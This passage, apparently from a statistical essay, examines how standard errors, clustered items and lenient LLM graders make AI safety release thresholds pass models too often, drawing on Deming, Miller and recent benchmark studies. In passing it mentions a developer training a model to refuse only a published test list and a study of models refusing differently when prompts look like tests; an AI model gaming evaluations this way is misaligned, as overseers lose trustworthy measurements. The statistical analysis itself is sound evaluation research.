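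Rerunning a benchmark cannot reveal the data variance, because the items stay the same. If the 400 items are easier than the population as a whole, they introduce the same error in every run. Averaging a thousand runs would give a very precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but would not reduce the gap between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, because they are based on prediction variance alone.

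This mistake gets worse with more runs. Suppose the model in the second row has a generalised accuracy exactly at the 90% threshold. The tester averages several runs on the same items, accurately measures the scatter between runs, and computes a margin from that scatter with k = 1.645.

| Runs | Standard error from the scatter between runs | True standard deviation over fresh sets of items | False acceptance |
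|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 points | 1.22 points | 12% |
| 5 | 0.55 points | 1.02 points | 19% |
| 25 | 0.24 points | 0.90 points | 33% |
| 100 | 0.12 points | 0.87 points | 41% |

Extra runs make the score more precise, reducing its true standard deviation from 1.22 to 0.87 points. But the reported standard error falls much faster, and the margin shrinks almost to zero.

The correct method, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends, is to average each item's results and then compute the standard error from the spread of these averages. In Miller's example, pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. Taking two answers per item then cuts the variance of the score by a third and taking four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

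A tester might also try to remove the scatter by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so reruns give identical results. In Miller's example with two possible answers per item, this eliminates the prediction variance but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total does not change. Wang observed a similar shift in the variance of score differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was data variance at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction variance at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

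### A benchmark that contains every item that matters

Suppose a regulator publishes a list of 400 prompts and cares only about how a model answers those. The list consists of 100 different requests, each in four nearly identical wordings. The model always passes 75 of the requests, and passes each wording of the other 25 with a probability of 60%. Its benchmark accuracy is again 90%.

The list is fixed, so chance affects only the model's answers. If the model answers each item in a separate conversation, passing one item by luck does not make it more likely to pass a near-copy, even though both have the same 60% chance. The near-copies therefore leave the standard error at 1.2 points, the same as for 400 unrelated requests with the same pass probabilities. A margin of 1.645 times this figure keeps false acceptance at about 5%, and one based on the simple standard error of 1.5 points is stricter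 than necessary.

If a model always answers the same way, it needs no margin at all. A model that passes 368 of the 400 items meets a 90% threshold on this list with certainty, although the usual margin rule would hold it back. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, treat benchmarks in this way when they study how well a random subset of items predicts the score on the full set. For k of N items, their standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores multiplied by

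√((N − k)/(k(N − 1)))

which is zero when the tester runs all N. On 44 text benchmarks, a random half of the items missed the full score by about one percentage point on average.

Near-copies still affect the score, because a request that appears in ten wordings counts ten times as much as a request that appears in one. The regulator has to decide whether the pass rate it wants to measure should weight requests this way, since widening the margin does not change the weighting.

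The result changes if the regulator cares about thousands of requests, of which the 100 on the list are a random sample. A fresh sample would replace all four wordings of a request together, so the benchmark contains only 100 independent draws of difficulty. The variance of the score is then 0.03/100 + 0.06/400, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A program that treats the 400 items as independent still reports 1.5 points, so the inflation factor is 1.41, and a model at the threshold has a 12% chance of release. The factor reaches 2 in the extreme case described earlier, where the model always passes or always fails all four wordings of a request.

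In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, the economists Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that sampling justifies an adjustment for clusters only if the population contains clusters that the sample lacks. They simulated a random sample that included members of all 100 clusters in the population. The ordinary standard error of the estimated effect, 0.004, was correct, while the cluster-adjusted one was 0.100. They add that researchers cannot decide whether to adjust from the data alone, because the answer depends on how they chose the sample and what they want to learn from it.

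Few safety questions concern a fixed list. Wang's example of a fixed list is a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only need to know those answers. If a regulator published its 400 requests, a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those, and a perfect score would be little evidence that it refuses others. People who want dangerous advice write their own requests, so a release decision needs at least generalised accuracy.

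### Counting what exists and predicting what comes next

W. Edwards Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study guides action on the material studied, as when a buyer samples a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the material, as when a trial of wheat varieties helps farmers choose what to plant next year.

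Deming distinguishes enumerative from analytic questions by imagining a complete count. Examining every unit would answer an enumerative question, apart from errors of measurement, but not an analytic one. He had already written in *Some thoughts on statistical inference* (1941) that last month's production, even if fully inspected, is only a sample of what the same machines might have made.

Checking a model against a regulator's fixed list is an enumerative study, but releasing it to the public is an analytic decision, because the outcome depends on the model's future answers, which even a complete run of the benchmark does not include. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, since no data reveal future conditions. On this view, the 5% in a release rule is the risk of a wrong decision only if future requests resemble the benchmark's items.

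Approving a factory process by its Cpk is an analytic decision too, because the buyer cares about parts the factory hasn't made yet. To predict those parts from the ones already measured, manufacturers rely on evidence that the process is stable. Deming thought that valid predictions about the next hundred or thousand measurements were possible once a process was in statistical control, and that it took at least 100 readings to judge whether it was. A benchmark run before release provides no such record of what users will ask.

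Deming's example of a careful prediction comes from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Its staff could measure an electrical resistor repeatedly to within about one part in a million, but they certified it as accurate only to within 0.005%, a range 50 times as wide. The wider range allowed for changes after the resistor went back to its owner, which the staff had not tested. They set the extra width from long experience with similar resistors. For AI models, the scatter between reruns corresponds to the one part in a million, and developers have much less experience to guide their choice of the wider figure.

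Princeton University researchers who tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs say their preliminary findings fit a growing number of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks. NIST's ARIA programme measures use separately. It combines model testing with red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

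### Is there a population of items?

Generalised accuracy lies between the score on a fixed list and behaviour in use, and some statisticians would doubt that it is well defined. Benchmark makers write their items or select them from existing material, seldom at random, and there is no complete list of dangerous requests to draw from. If there is no population, neither the standard deviation over fresh sets of items nor a margin based on it has a clear meaning.

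Deming's papers support this objection. Deming used the term "judgment sample" for items that experts choose because they seem suitable, and considered such a sample "worth no more than the reputation of the man that signs the report" for estimating how common something is. Deming also wanted teachers to replace the word "population" with "frame", meaning an actual collection of units that someone could select and examine. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) applies a similar standard to comparisons of AI agents. It makes no claims about future agents without either a sampling frame or good reason to treat the agents as exchangeable, meaning that unseen agents do not differ systematically from those already tested.

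Deming accepted judgment samples in analytic studies, and pointed out that much scientific knowledge came from patients who happened to attend a particular clinic. In those trials, researchers randomly assign patients from the same group to one of two treatments and compare the results, which can be informative even if the patients are unusual. But a release threshold applies to an absolute pass rate, which an unusual selection of items shifts directly.

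The usual reply is that the population is a modelling assumption. Miller supposes a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of items in order to study the skill behind the answers. This assumes that another set of items produced in the same way would have been an equally good benchmark. NIST asks evaluators to state such assumptions openly and recommends statistical models that let evaluators check some of them.

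A tester who states the population can find out where the assumption fails. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, so a model's generalised accuracy depends on how much chemistry the population contains. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so experts may fail to balance a benchmark even when they try.

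The wrong mix of items can cause a larger error than sampling does. In the earlier example with 400 unrelated items, the model passes a quarter of the items only 60% of the time, and its score averages 90%. If 40% of the requests in the population are that hard, the model's generalised accuracy is 84%. With a threshold of 90%, the developer would release it as often as a model whose generalised accuracy is exactly 90%. Adding items in the same proportions would not help, because the score would only get closer to 90%.

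Testers can check for this by asking a second team to write a benchmark to the same specification. If each team writes 400 unrelated items and the model passes about 90%, the difference between the two scores should have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap of much more than 4 points would suggest that the result depends on who wrote the items. Close agreement would not rule out a blind spot that both teams share.

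The specification should list the topics, languages and methods of attack the benchmark covers. Deming adopted a similar rule after an airline claimed that nine of its aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He required engineers to state the range of stresses in advance and to accept that the results were valid only within it.

The objection is right about benchmarks with no such specification, because nobody can say which pass rate their standard errors describe. It does not apply when the items are sampled from a real list. A developer with records of last month's requests, for example, can draw items from them at random, much as Albertini and colleagues recommend drawing test cases in realistic proportions. The standard error then describes the pass rate over last month's requests, and the developer still has to assume that next month's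 users will ask for similar things.

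## Items that share prompts

Benchmark makers seldom write every item from scratch, since it is quicker to write a few dozen prompts and vary each one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 descriptions of a protein-design task, each completed with three targets: a human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each model answered the resulting 141 prompts five times, so its 705 answers are based on 47 task descriptions.

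Items can also share material in other ways. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, presents each problem in ten languages. Reading tests such as DROP ask many questions about one passage. People who try to make a model misbehave may wrap one attack, such as a role-play story, around hundreds of different requests. An attacker may also adapt each message to the model's last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts a hundred such messages as one trial because they are not independent of one another.

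A cluster is a group of items whose results tend to agree because the items have something in common. If a role-play story makes a model fail one item, the same story will probably make it fail another, so the second result adds less information than the first.

### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has n items in clusters of m items each. A result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with variance σ² = p(1 − p). The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the results of two items in the same cluster, so their covariance is ρσ². Results from different clusters are independent.

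The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The benchmark has n variances. Each item shares its cluster with m − 1 others, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ². The variance of the number of passes is therefore nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the pass rate:

Var(p̂) = (p(1 − p)/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

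The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent items. The bracketed part is the design effect, a term from survey sampling, and its square root is the inflation factor r. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would produce an equally precise score.

Here, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and clustering does not increase the standard error. If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and each cluster provides only as much information as a single item.

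Suppose a tester fills in 50 templates in 20 ways each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 208 independent ones. With a release threshold of 90%, the simple standard error is 0.95 points, but the score's true standard deviation is 2.08 points. If the tester uses a margin of 1.645 simple standard errors, a model needs a score of at least 91.6% to be released. By the formula Φ(−k/r), a model whose true pass rate is exactly 90% reaches that score about 23% of the time instead of 5%. To bring the rate back to 5%, the tester would have to require a score of 93.4%.

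The next table gives the design effect for other cluster sizes and correlations. The figure in brackets is the false acceptance rate at k = 1.645.

| Items per cluster | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 (7%) | 1.8 (11%) | 3.0 (17%) |
| 20 | 2.0 (12%) | 4.8 (23%) | 10.5 (31%) |
| 100 | 6.0 (25%) | 20.8 (36%) | 50.5 (41%) |

A weak correlation can increase the standard error as much as a strong one if the clusters are larger. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a language model's judgements, estimated a correlation of only 0.066 between observations of the same item. But it had about 133 observations per item, so its 8,387 observations gave about as much information as 870 independent ones.

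Adding more variants of the same templates raises the effective sample size very little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 250 in the example. If the tester filled in each template in 1,000 ways, the 50,000 items would be equivalent to 249 independent ones. The simple standard error would still shrink as if all 50,000 were independent, and the false acceptance rate would rise to 45%. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 100 templates would raise the effective sample size much more, from 208 to 357.

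The same limit applies to repeated answers to a single question. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the design effect for this case. If the correlation between answers is 0.2, they provide no more information than five independent answers, however many are sampled.

### Miller's clustered standard error

A tester usually doesn't know ρ, and real clusters differ in size. Social scientists have dealt with both problems since the 1980s by estimating the dependence directly from the data. Miller brought their method to language model evaluation in 2024. If s_ic is the result on item i of cluster c, s̄ is the overall pass rate and SE is the simple standard error, then

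SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Each bracketed difference is how far one result is above or below the average. The three sums run over the clusters, the items in each cluster, and the other items in the same cluster, so they cover every pair of items that share a cluster. The product of the two differences is positive if both items passed or both failed, and negative if only one passed. Dividing the sum by n² gives the pairs' contribution to the variance of the average.

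If results within a cluster match no more often than results from different clusters, the products roughly cancel and the simple standard error remains. If results within a cluster always match, the formula counts each cluster as one observation.

In a shorter form of the same calculation, the tester adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each total, sums the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. Suppose a model passes all 20 items from each of 40 templates and 10 of the 20 items from each of the other 10 templates, for a pass rate of 90%. At that rate, the expected number of passes per template is 18. Forty clusters are 2 above it and ten are 8 below, so the squares add up to 40 × 4 + 10 × 64 = 800. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives 2.8 points, about three times the simple standard error of 0.95.

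Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last column shows what the false acceptance rate would be using the simple standard error with k = 1.645.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 29% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 19% |
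| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 7% |

DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. This difference in cluster size explains part of the gap between them.

### Newer measurements

Later studies have found inflation of a similar size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, reports figures close to those in the worked example. It collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and estimated a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses gave as much precision as 407 independent ones. A release rule that ignored this would have a false acceptance rate of about 25%.

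*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,180 questions generated from 118 rules for diagnosing faults in industrial equipment. Its confidence intervals were 3.2 times as wide when the rule, rather than the question, was the unit of analysis. The paper also reports an intracluster correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample of about 130, which would make the intervals about six times as wide. Those two figures don't fit its other results. A model's accuracy varied from rule to rule with a standard deviation of about 0.22, which implies a correlation between single questions of roughly 0.2 and an effective sample near 500. The figure of 0.896 seems to describe how reliably 44 questions measure a model's average on one rule. Using it to calculate the design effect overstates how much the shared rules widen the intervals.

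*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 attacks on AI agents, generated from 266 pairs of tasks. Of the 9,199 unsafe actions, 84.9% followed attacks that reached the agent through a service's response rather than a local file. The 95% interval, clustered by task, is 80.1% to 89.4%. Treating the unsafe actions as independent would give 84.2% to 85.6%, which is less than a sixth as wide. This is an extreme case because each task pair fixes the route of the attack, which makes ρ equal to 1. Pass rates usually vary within a task as well, so ρ is usually below 1.

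Sometimes clustering makes almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses data from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Clustering by prompt changed the variance by less than 0.1% for 99% of model pairs, because visitors rarely submit the same prompt twice.

AI developers publish little that would let outsiders make the correction. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found none that described the dependence between results. One of these, the Claude 2 model card, reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a refusal. If each prompt is counted as one result, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic took five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers, so readers cannot work out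 how often a user would receive one.

### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters. The formula uses distances from the benchmark's observed average instead of the true pass rate, and each cluster pulls that average towards itself, which shortens the distances. With C clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the correct value. The estimate also varies a lot from one benchmark to another because it is calculated from only C cluster totals.

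If the cluster averages are normally distributed, a margin of 1.645 clustered standard errors gives a false acceptance rate of 11% with 5 clusters, 8% with 10 and 6% with 20. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller. It adds that tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

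Fifty clusters may still be too few for a high release threshold, because cluster averages near 100% are far from normally distributed. If a model passes either all or none of the items from each template, 50 templates give the same 11% false acceptance rate at a 90% threshold as 50 independent items.

When there are few clusters, the method used to calculate a p-value can decide whether a finding counts as significant. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether training changes how often models refuse requests when a prompt looks like a test. With 20 items as clusters, the standard method gave p = 0.050 and a bootstrap that redraws whole items gave p = 0.062. The planned full version uses 480 items.

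A perfect score makes both the simple and the clustered standard error zero, and clustering makes perfect scores more common. A system with a true pass rate of 99% passes all of 300 independent items about 5% of the time. Kaur recommends handling such cases with the beta-binomial model, which lets the pass probability vary from cluster to cluster. Under that model, with 30 clusters of 10 items and ρ = 0.1, the same system gets a perfect score about 12% of the time. A developer using an exact bound that assumes independent items would therefore also release the system too often.

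### Clusters of unequal size

When clusters differ in size, the average size understates the damage. The variance depends on the number of pairs of items that share a cluster, and large clusters contain most of the pairs. If m_c is the size of cluster c and ρ is the same everywhere, the design effect becomes

1 + (Σ m_c²/n − 1)ρ

Suppose that 5 of the 50 templates supply 110 items each and the other 45 supply 10 each. The average is still 20 items per template, but the average weighted by template size, Σ m_c²/n, is 65. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 13.8, compared with 4.8 when every template supplies 20 items, and the false acceptance rate rises from 23% to 33%.

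*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, uses 200 harmful queries. Of these, 66 are questions about laboratory protocols, many of them near-copies of each other. The largest groups of near-copies contain 12, 9 and 7 questions. *FUSE* subtracts 38 redundant queries, which leaves 162 effective ones, and concludes that an interval calculated as if all 200 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

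The published inflation factor of 1.11 would be about right if the testers deleted the 38 extra copies. But the score averages all 200 queries, so a group of 12 near-copies has 12 times the weight of a single query. If near-copies always gave the same result, the design effect would be 2.43, the effective sample size 82, and the inflation factor 1.56. False acceptance would then be 15% rather than the 7% that 1.11 implies. The published factor is correct for the full set only if the correlation within groups is about 0.16, which seems low for almost identical questions.

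Miller's formula works unchanged when clusters differ in size and, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, when they differ in how strongly their items agree. It still needs many clusters, none of which may dominate. If one template supplies half the items, the result depends mainly on how the model handles that template. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, prove that their estimate of an average score becomes approximately normal under similar conditions on the clusters.

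### Dependence that nobody labelled

The clustered formula requires a label that assigns each item to a cluster, and many safety benchmarks have none. One example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, all written by a single language model. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of the requests were near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and that only about 11% were unique at 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of mathematics problems.

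*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reached a very different count. It combined AdvBench with other sets and removed duplicates, also at a threshold of 0.85, and kept 360 of the 520 requests. The number of distinct items evidently depends on how researchers measure similarity and what they count as unique. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to ρ, which concerns results. A model may respond differently to two nearly identical requests, or fail two requests with no words in common because both exploit the same weakness.

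Sometimes an analysis clusters by the wrong label even though the right one is available. *JudgeSense* (2026) examines language models that grade text. Its test items come from a smaller number of sources, such as 250 relevance items from 50 search topics. For two of its four tasks, the script did not read the field that identified the source, so the intervals it printed as clustered by source were clustered by item. The output gave no sign of the mistake, though correcting it did not change the conclusions.

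A shared writer is harder to deal with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the candidate questions for *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a set of 987 harmful questions based on Wikipedia articles. A tester can cluster the questions by source document, which the dataset records, but not by writer, because there is only one. If the writer's habits produced a correlation of just 0.01 among 1,000 items, the design effect would be 11 and the false acceptance rate about 31%. The results would not show this, because the habits would shift the whole score. Measuring the effect would require items from several writers.

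### Items that share two things

Suppose that a tester combines 50 harmful requests with 20 attacks to make 1,000 items. Each item shares its request with 19 others and its attack with 49 others. If a shared request produces a correlation of 0.2 and a shared attack produces one of 0.1, the design effect is

1 + 19 × 0.2 + 49 × 0.1 = 9.7

A tester who clusters only by request finds a design effect of 4.8 and misses the part due to attacks. The standard error is then too small by a factor of 1.42, and false acceptance is 12%. If the tester clusters only by attack, false acceptance is 10%. To include both sources of variance, the tester can add the two clustered variances and subtract the simple variance, which both contain. In units of the simple variance, this gives 4.8 + 5.9 − 1 = 9.7. But the benchmark has only 20 attacks, so the estimate of their contribution will be unreliable.

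Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, but the uncertainty in this ratio depends heavily on the choice of cluster. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 if they cluster by prompt and 5.7 to 77.6 if they cluster by model, which is about 3.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Every model received the same prompts, so each answer shares a prompt with some answers and a model with others.

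Clusters can be nested, as when one request has several wordings and each wording has several answers. Clustering at the highest level then also accounts for dependence within the lower levels. The study of attacks on agents clusters by task and states that its intervals leave out the dependence between tasks set in the same scenario, so they are probably still too narrow.

### When correlation is no reason to cluster

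Abadie and colleagues' argument about sampling implies that correlation between results is not by itself a sufficient reason to cluster items.

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from the millions that users sent last month. Requests on the same topic tend to pass or fail together, but the simple standard error is still correct because drawing one request about poisons does not make drawing another more likely. A tester who picks 50 topics and then writes 20 requests on each is sampling in groups, and has to use clustered standard errors even if ρ is the same.

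The three situations in the next table all have 50 templates, 1,000 items, a 90% pass rate and a ρ of 0.2. They differ only in how many templates the population contains.

| Templates in the population | True standard deviation of the score | False acceptance with the simple standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 2.08 points | 23% |
| 100 | 1.59 points | 16% |
| Only these 50 | 0.85 points | 3% |

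In the last row, a new benchmark would use the same templates with different wording filled in. Differences between templates would then not add to the variation in the score, so even the simple standard error would be slightly too large.

In the final version of their paper (2022), Abadie and colleagues also dispute the common belief that unnecessary clustering does no harm. They estimated the effect of college on earnings from 2.6 million US census records that covered every state. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times as large as the ordinary one, while their own method, which adjusts for having data from every state, made it about three times as large as the ordinary one.

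If the 1,000 items are really independent, a release rule that uses the margin for a design effect of 4.8 will reject many good models. A model with a true pass rate of 93% has a 30% chance of release under that margin, compared with 96% under the simple margin.

### What this means for hand-built benchmarks

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises testers to cluster standard errors by "the unit of randomization", such as the passage in a reading test. Hand-built benchmarks seldom have such a unit, because their makers chose the passages, templates and attacks rather than sampling them at random. The tester therefore has to decide what would change if another team built the benchmark to the same specification.

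Items belong in the same cluster if they share material that a second team would replace when building the benchmark from the same specification. That team would write its own templates and find its own passages, so items that share a template or a passage should be clustered. There is no reason to cluster by features that the specification fixes. If it names 20 categories of harm, every version of the benchmark will contain those 20, and clustering by category would widen the margin unnecessarily.

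How to cluster results depends on the claim as well as the benchmark. For a claim about the ten languages of MGSM, a tester should cluster by problem, not by language. For a claim about all the languages that users speak, the ten languages are a small sample, so the tester should also cluster by language. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) clustered MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects with about 859 questions each, by subject. It found a median design effect of 1.88 for the difference between two models, but 31.5 for one pair. That correction makes sense for a claim about academic knowledge in general but would be excessive for a claim about those 14 subjects.

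Where the specification doesn't settle whether to cluster, a developer with a high cost ratio should normally do so, because a margin that is too wide is a less serious mistake than one that is too narrow. Benchmark makers could remove much of the doubt by recording the template, source document, attack and writer of every item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intracluster correlation with their results, which would let readers check the margin.

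## Items marked by the same grader

The items of a benchmark may come from many templates and documents, but one grader usually marks them all. On large safety benchmarks the grader is often a language model, or LLM judge. Some of the grader's mistakes vary at random from answer to answer, and their effect on the score shrinks as the benchmark grows. Others come from a standard that is too lenient or too strict. These shift the marks on every item in the same direction, so adding items does not reduce their effect.

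### Random mistakes and a shifted standard

Suppose a grader marks 2,000 answers, wrongly passing about ten and wrongly failing about ten, and makes each mistake independently of the others. The mistakes mostly cancel in the pass rate, and the simple standard error already includes the remaining random error because each marked result is still an independent pass or fail.

Language models make mistakes of this kind. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict on the same question. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use. Averaging over many items removes most of this noise. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini marked the same 200 answers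 per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

A grader can also give the same marks every time and still be wrong. A lenient grader might pass a refusal that goes on to give half of the dangerous instructions. If this adds 20 undeserved passes in 2,000 answers, it will add about 200 in 20,000, and the score will be one percentage point too high in both cases.

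Even random grading mistakes shift the score if the wrong passes and wrong fails are unequal in number. Suppose a grader gets a random 2% of its verdicts wrong, and 1,900 of the 2,000 answers are acceptable. It then wrongly fails 38 answers and wrongly passes 2, so the score is 93.2% instead of 95%. A longer benchmark would have the same 1.8-point error.

### The variance that more items cannot remove

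A developer can usually choose among several graders that seem equally suitable. Let τ be the standard deviation of their leniency, in points of the pass rate, and suppose that their average leniency is zero. If the developer picks one grader at random, the measured score is the true pass rate plus a sampling error plus that grader's leniency. The last two are independent, so their variances add:

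Var(p̂) = SE² + τ²

The first term shrinks in proportion to the number of items, and the second doesn't depend on it at all. The inflation factor is therefore √(1 + τ²/SE²), and a model exactly at the threshold passes with probability

Φ(−k/√(1 + τ²/SE²))

The next table shows this probability for a threshold of 95% and k = 1.645.

| Items | Standard error | τ = 0.5 points | τ = 1 point | τ = 2 points |
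|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.54 points | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.49 points | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| 20,000 | 0.15 points | 31% | 40% | 45% |

When a tester adds items from new templates, the inflation factor due to shared templates stays about the same. With a shared grader, the factor rises with every added item, because the margin narrows while τ, the standard deviation of leniency across graders, doesn't change. At 20,000 items the margin is 0.25 points. If τ is one point, about 40% of graders are lenient by more than this margin, so the release decision depends largely on which grader the developer chose.

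When one grader marks every item, the whole benchmark is one cluster, in the sense used for shared prompts. The intracluster correlation is about 0.002 when τ is one point, but with 2,000 items in the cluster this gives a design effect of 5.2. The clustered standard error does not capture this effect, because with a single cluster the differences from the overall average add up to zero.

### One grader with a fixed bias

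Most developers choose a grader once and keep it. Its leniency is then a fixed bias b, positive for a lenient grader and negative for a severe one. The scores of a model at the threshold centre on p0 + b, and the model needs p0 + k·SE to pass. Its chance of release is

Φ((b/SE − k)/r)

where r now covers only other sources of dependence, such as shared templates, and equals 1 if there are none. With a threshold of 95%, k = 1.645 and a grader that is one point too lenient, a model at the threshold is released 16% of the time with 200 items, 66% with 2,000 and almost always with 20,000. Repeating the evaluation with the same grader would only confirm the wrong decision.

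Conversely, an overly severe grader makes release less likely. With 2,000 items, a model whose true pass rate is 96.5% has about a 95% chance of release if the grader is unbiased, but only about a 25% chance if the grader is one percentage point too severe.

### Messing's measurements on a safety benchmark

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much of a safety score's uncertainty comes from the graders. Messing gave four models 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 categories of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. The models were GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three answers left 141 items, each a prompt with one model's answer. Three language models graded them under varied prompt wordings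 and in repeated calls. Messing then used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average score among its sources.

| Source | Share of variance | Shrinks as items are added |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in the graders' average leniency | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Graders' disagreements about particular items | 16.7% | Yes |
| Graders' different reactions to prompt wording | 12.4% | No |
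| Everything else | about 6% | Partly |

Two of the sources, which together account for 56% of the variance, cannot be reduced by adding items. Ten times as many items would therefore cut the standard deviation of the score by at most 22%, compared with 68% under the simple formula. Repeated calls to the same grader contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, in line with the narrow intervals in *MÖVE*.

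The graders rated about 94% of the answers safe. They disagreed mostly about the other 6%, borderline cases where the question was whether a refusal was adequate. Whether a model meets a 95% release threshold depends on these cases, so high overall agreement between graders is weak evidence that the release decision is sound.

In this application and a second one on political ideology, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, an inflation factor of 2.1 to 3.3. A release rule with k = 1.645 would have a false acceptance rate of 22% to 31% if its standard errors were too small by the same amount.

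Messing also tested how interval coverage changes as the number of items grows, using 4,676 pairs of answers from the voting site Arena. Three graders scored each pair under five prompt wordings, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. Messing then drew samples of different sizes and computed ordinary 95% intervals from a single grader and wording. Coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around one grader's average. If the errors are roughly normal, 78% coverage corresponds to an inflation factor of 1.6 and a false acceptance rate of about 15%. Intervals that included the variance between graders and wordings maintained coverage of at least 95%.

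The AILuminate percentages are rough because they rest on only three graders and 36 prompts, all in English, from which the 141 items come. With three graders, if leniency is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. To check whether one unusual grader caused the result, Messing left out each grader in turn. The grader-related share stayed between 68% and 83%, compared with 73% for all three, so the broad conclusion is more credible than the exact figures.

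The shares also describe Messing's panel, not AILuminate's official grader, which since version 1.2 has been a single deterministic program trained by MLCommons. Such a program gives the same response the same score every time, but it can still be biased. The analysis does not account for a grader that is lenient towards one model and strict towards another, which matters a lot for a decision about a single model. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work.

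### How far graders differ, and how they change

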